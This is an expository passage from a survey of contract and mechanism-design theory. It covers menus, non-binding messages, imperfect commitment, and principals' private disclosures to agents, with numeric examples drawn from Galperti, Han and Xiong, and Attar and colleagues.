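Galperti gives two reasons why plain menus are not enough. One is that a principal may need to reveal her type without changing her menu. In Galperti's example, two principals, Ana and Bea, each offer items 1 and 2. The agent gains only if he takes the item that matches Ana's type from both of them, so he needs to know her type. Bea earns 1. She could add a third item, which would earn her 3 if the agent still took the matching item from Ana. But with Bea's third item, he would gain 3 by taking the wrong item from Ana and only 2 by taking the right one, and Bea would earn nothing.

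Bea is therefore deterred only if Ana keeps both items on offer. Ana can do this and still reveal her type if she is allowed to label the items differently depending on her type. With plain menus, types who offered both items would look the same to the agent, and a type who dropped an item to distinguish herself would no longer deter Bea.

The other reason is that a principal may want to conceal her type and still choose the outcome later. In another of Galperti's examples, Bea offers the agent a safe item, always worth 2 to him, and two risky items, each worth 3 or nothing depending on what Ana chooses. If he thinks Ana's two choices are equally likely, a risky item is worth 1.5 to him on average, so he takes the safe one, and Ana earns 7 or 6 depending on her type. If she offered only the item she wanted, he would know which risky item was worth 3 and take it, and she would earn −1. Ana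 therefore gains from concealing her type even though the example has private values.

Galperti replaces the two principles with two other ways to find all the equilibrium outcomes, provided that no principal chooses her offer at random.

1. If only the agent can act after the offers, each principal offers a menu and privately sends him a message naming one of her types. The message costs nothing and does not bind her.
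2. If the principals can also act, each offers a list of direct mechanisms. Every mechanism on the list depends only on her own report, and all of them limit her to the same subset of types. The agent chooses one mechanism, and she reports her type truthfully.

In the second case, the principal uses the subset to reveal as much about her type to the agent as she wants, and her report lets her influence the outcome after he has chosen.

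Han and Xiong (2026), in *Contracting with Imperfect Commitment*, add messages to menus for a different reason. Their principals have no private information, but each can commit to only part of the deal. For example, a firm may promise a salary but decide the workload later. The agent's choice from a menu then reveals something about him, which influences the firm's later decision. Two choices with the same salary can lead to different workloads, so a menu of salaries does not fully describe the contract. Han and Xiong show that, with one principal or several, the modeller can use menus in which each item also carries a non-binding recommendation for the later decision.

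Plain commitment is still enough when the principal can only adjust a promised amount within fixed limits. Suppose an insurer wants the final premium to be 100 but knows it will be tempted to charge 120 after hearing from the customer. If it may adjust the premium by at most 10, it can set the starting premium at 90, which it will then raise to 100.

### Telling some agents and not others

When several principals compete for several agents, menus can fail to simplify the problem even if no principal has private information. A standard mechanism is a public rule that turns the agents' messages into a decision. *Keeping the Agents in the Dark* (Attar, Campioni and colleagues, 2025) studies principals who may also privately tell each agent something about how their mechanisms work. For example, an auctioneer might tell only some bidders the reserve price.

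Such private disclosures can raise the payoff a principal is sure to earn. In one example, Ana tries to match her decision to a state that is equally likely to be left or right. Bea earns 5 if Ana matches the state and 6 if she does not, and Ana loses whatever Bea earns. Bea chooses between X and Y, which affects only the three agents, Carl, Dan and Ed. Carl and Dan know the state, Ed does not, and all three get the same payoff.

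| State | Ana matches, Bea chooses X | Ana matches, Bea chooses Y | Ana does not match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 8 | 1 | 4.5 |
| Right | 1 | 8 | 4.5 |

Ana has to learn the state from the agents. With standard mechanisms, there are equilibria in which they help her and Bea earns only 5. Suppose instead that Bea chooses at random, with X somewhat more likely than Y, and tells only Carl the result. If the state is left and Bea has chosen Y, Carl wants Ana to get the state wrong, since he would then earn 4.5 instead of 1. Ana therefore cannot hold Bea to 5 if Carl's messages influence her decision. Ed has nothing to tell Ana about the state, so she would have to rely on Dan. But Dan thinks X is more likely, so he wants Ana to choose left in both states, and Bea would earn 6 when the state is right. Attar and colleagues show that Bea earns at least 5 + 1/6 in every equilibrium if she can make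 private disclosures.

Private disclosures can also support outcomes that no standard mechanism can. In a second example, Ana and Bea each earn 10 if they coordinate their decisions in a way that depends on a state only Dan knows. Bea sends Carl and Dan each the number 1 or 2. She chooses X if the numbers match, which happens two-thirds of the time, and Y otherwise. Neither agent can infer anything about her decision from his own number, but the two numbers together determine it. The agents report their numbers to Ana, and Dan also reports the state.

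In one state, Dan earns 3 from honesty if Bea has chosen X and 7.5 if she has chosen Y, for an expected payoff of 4.5. If he lies about the state, he earns 5 or 3.5, which also gives an expected payoff of 4.5, so he is willing to be honest. If he knew that Bea had chosen X, he would lie to get 5 instead of 3. Ana therefore has to learn Bea's decision through agents who do not know it themselves. Attar and colleagues prove that no equilibrium in standard mechanisms gives both principals 10, however many messages the agents can send.

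Attar and colleagues also give a new revelation principle for these games. The modeller can assume that each principal sends every agent one private signal and then asks him for his type and the signals he received from her competitors. The principals do not randomise over mechanisms, and the agents report truthfully in equilibrium. Further rounds of communication do not change the set of equilibrium outcomes.

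The result requires at least two agents, because a principal's private messages must be meaningless to each agent alone. If uninformed principals share a single agent, the modeller can still assume they offer menus.
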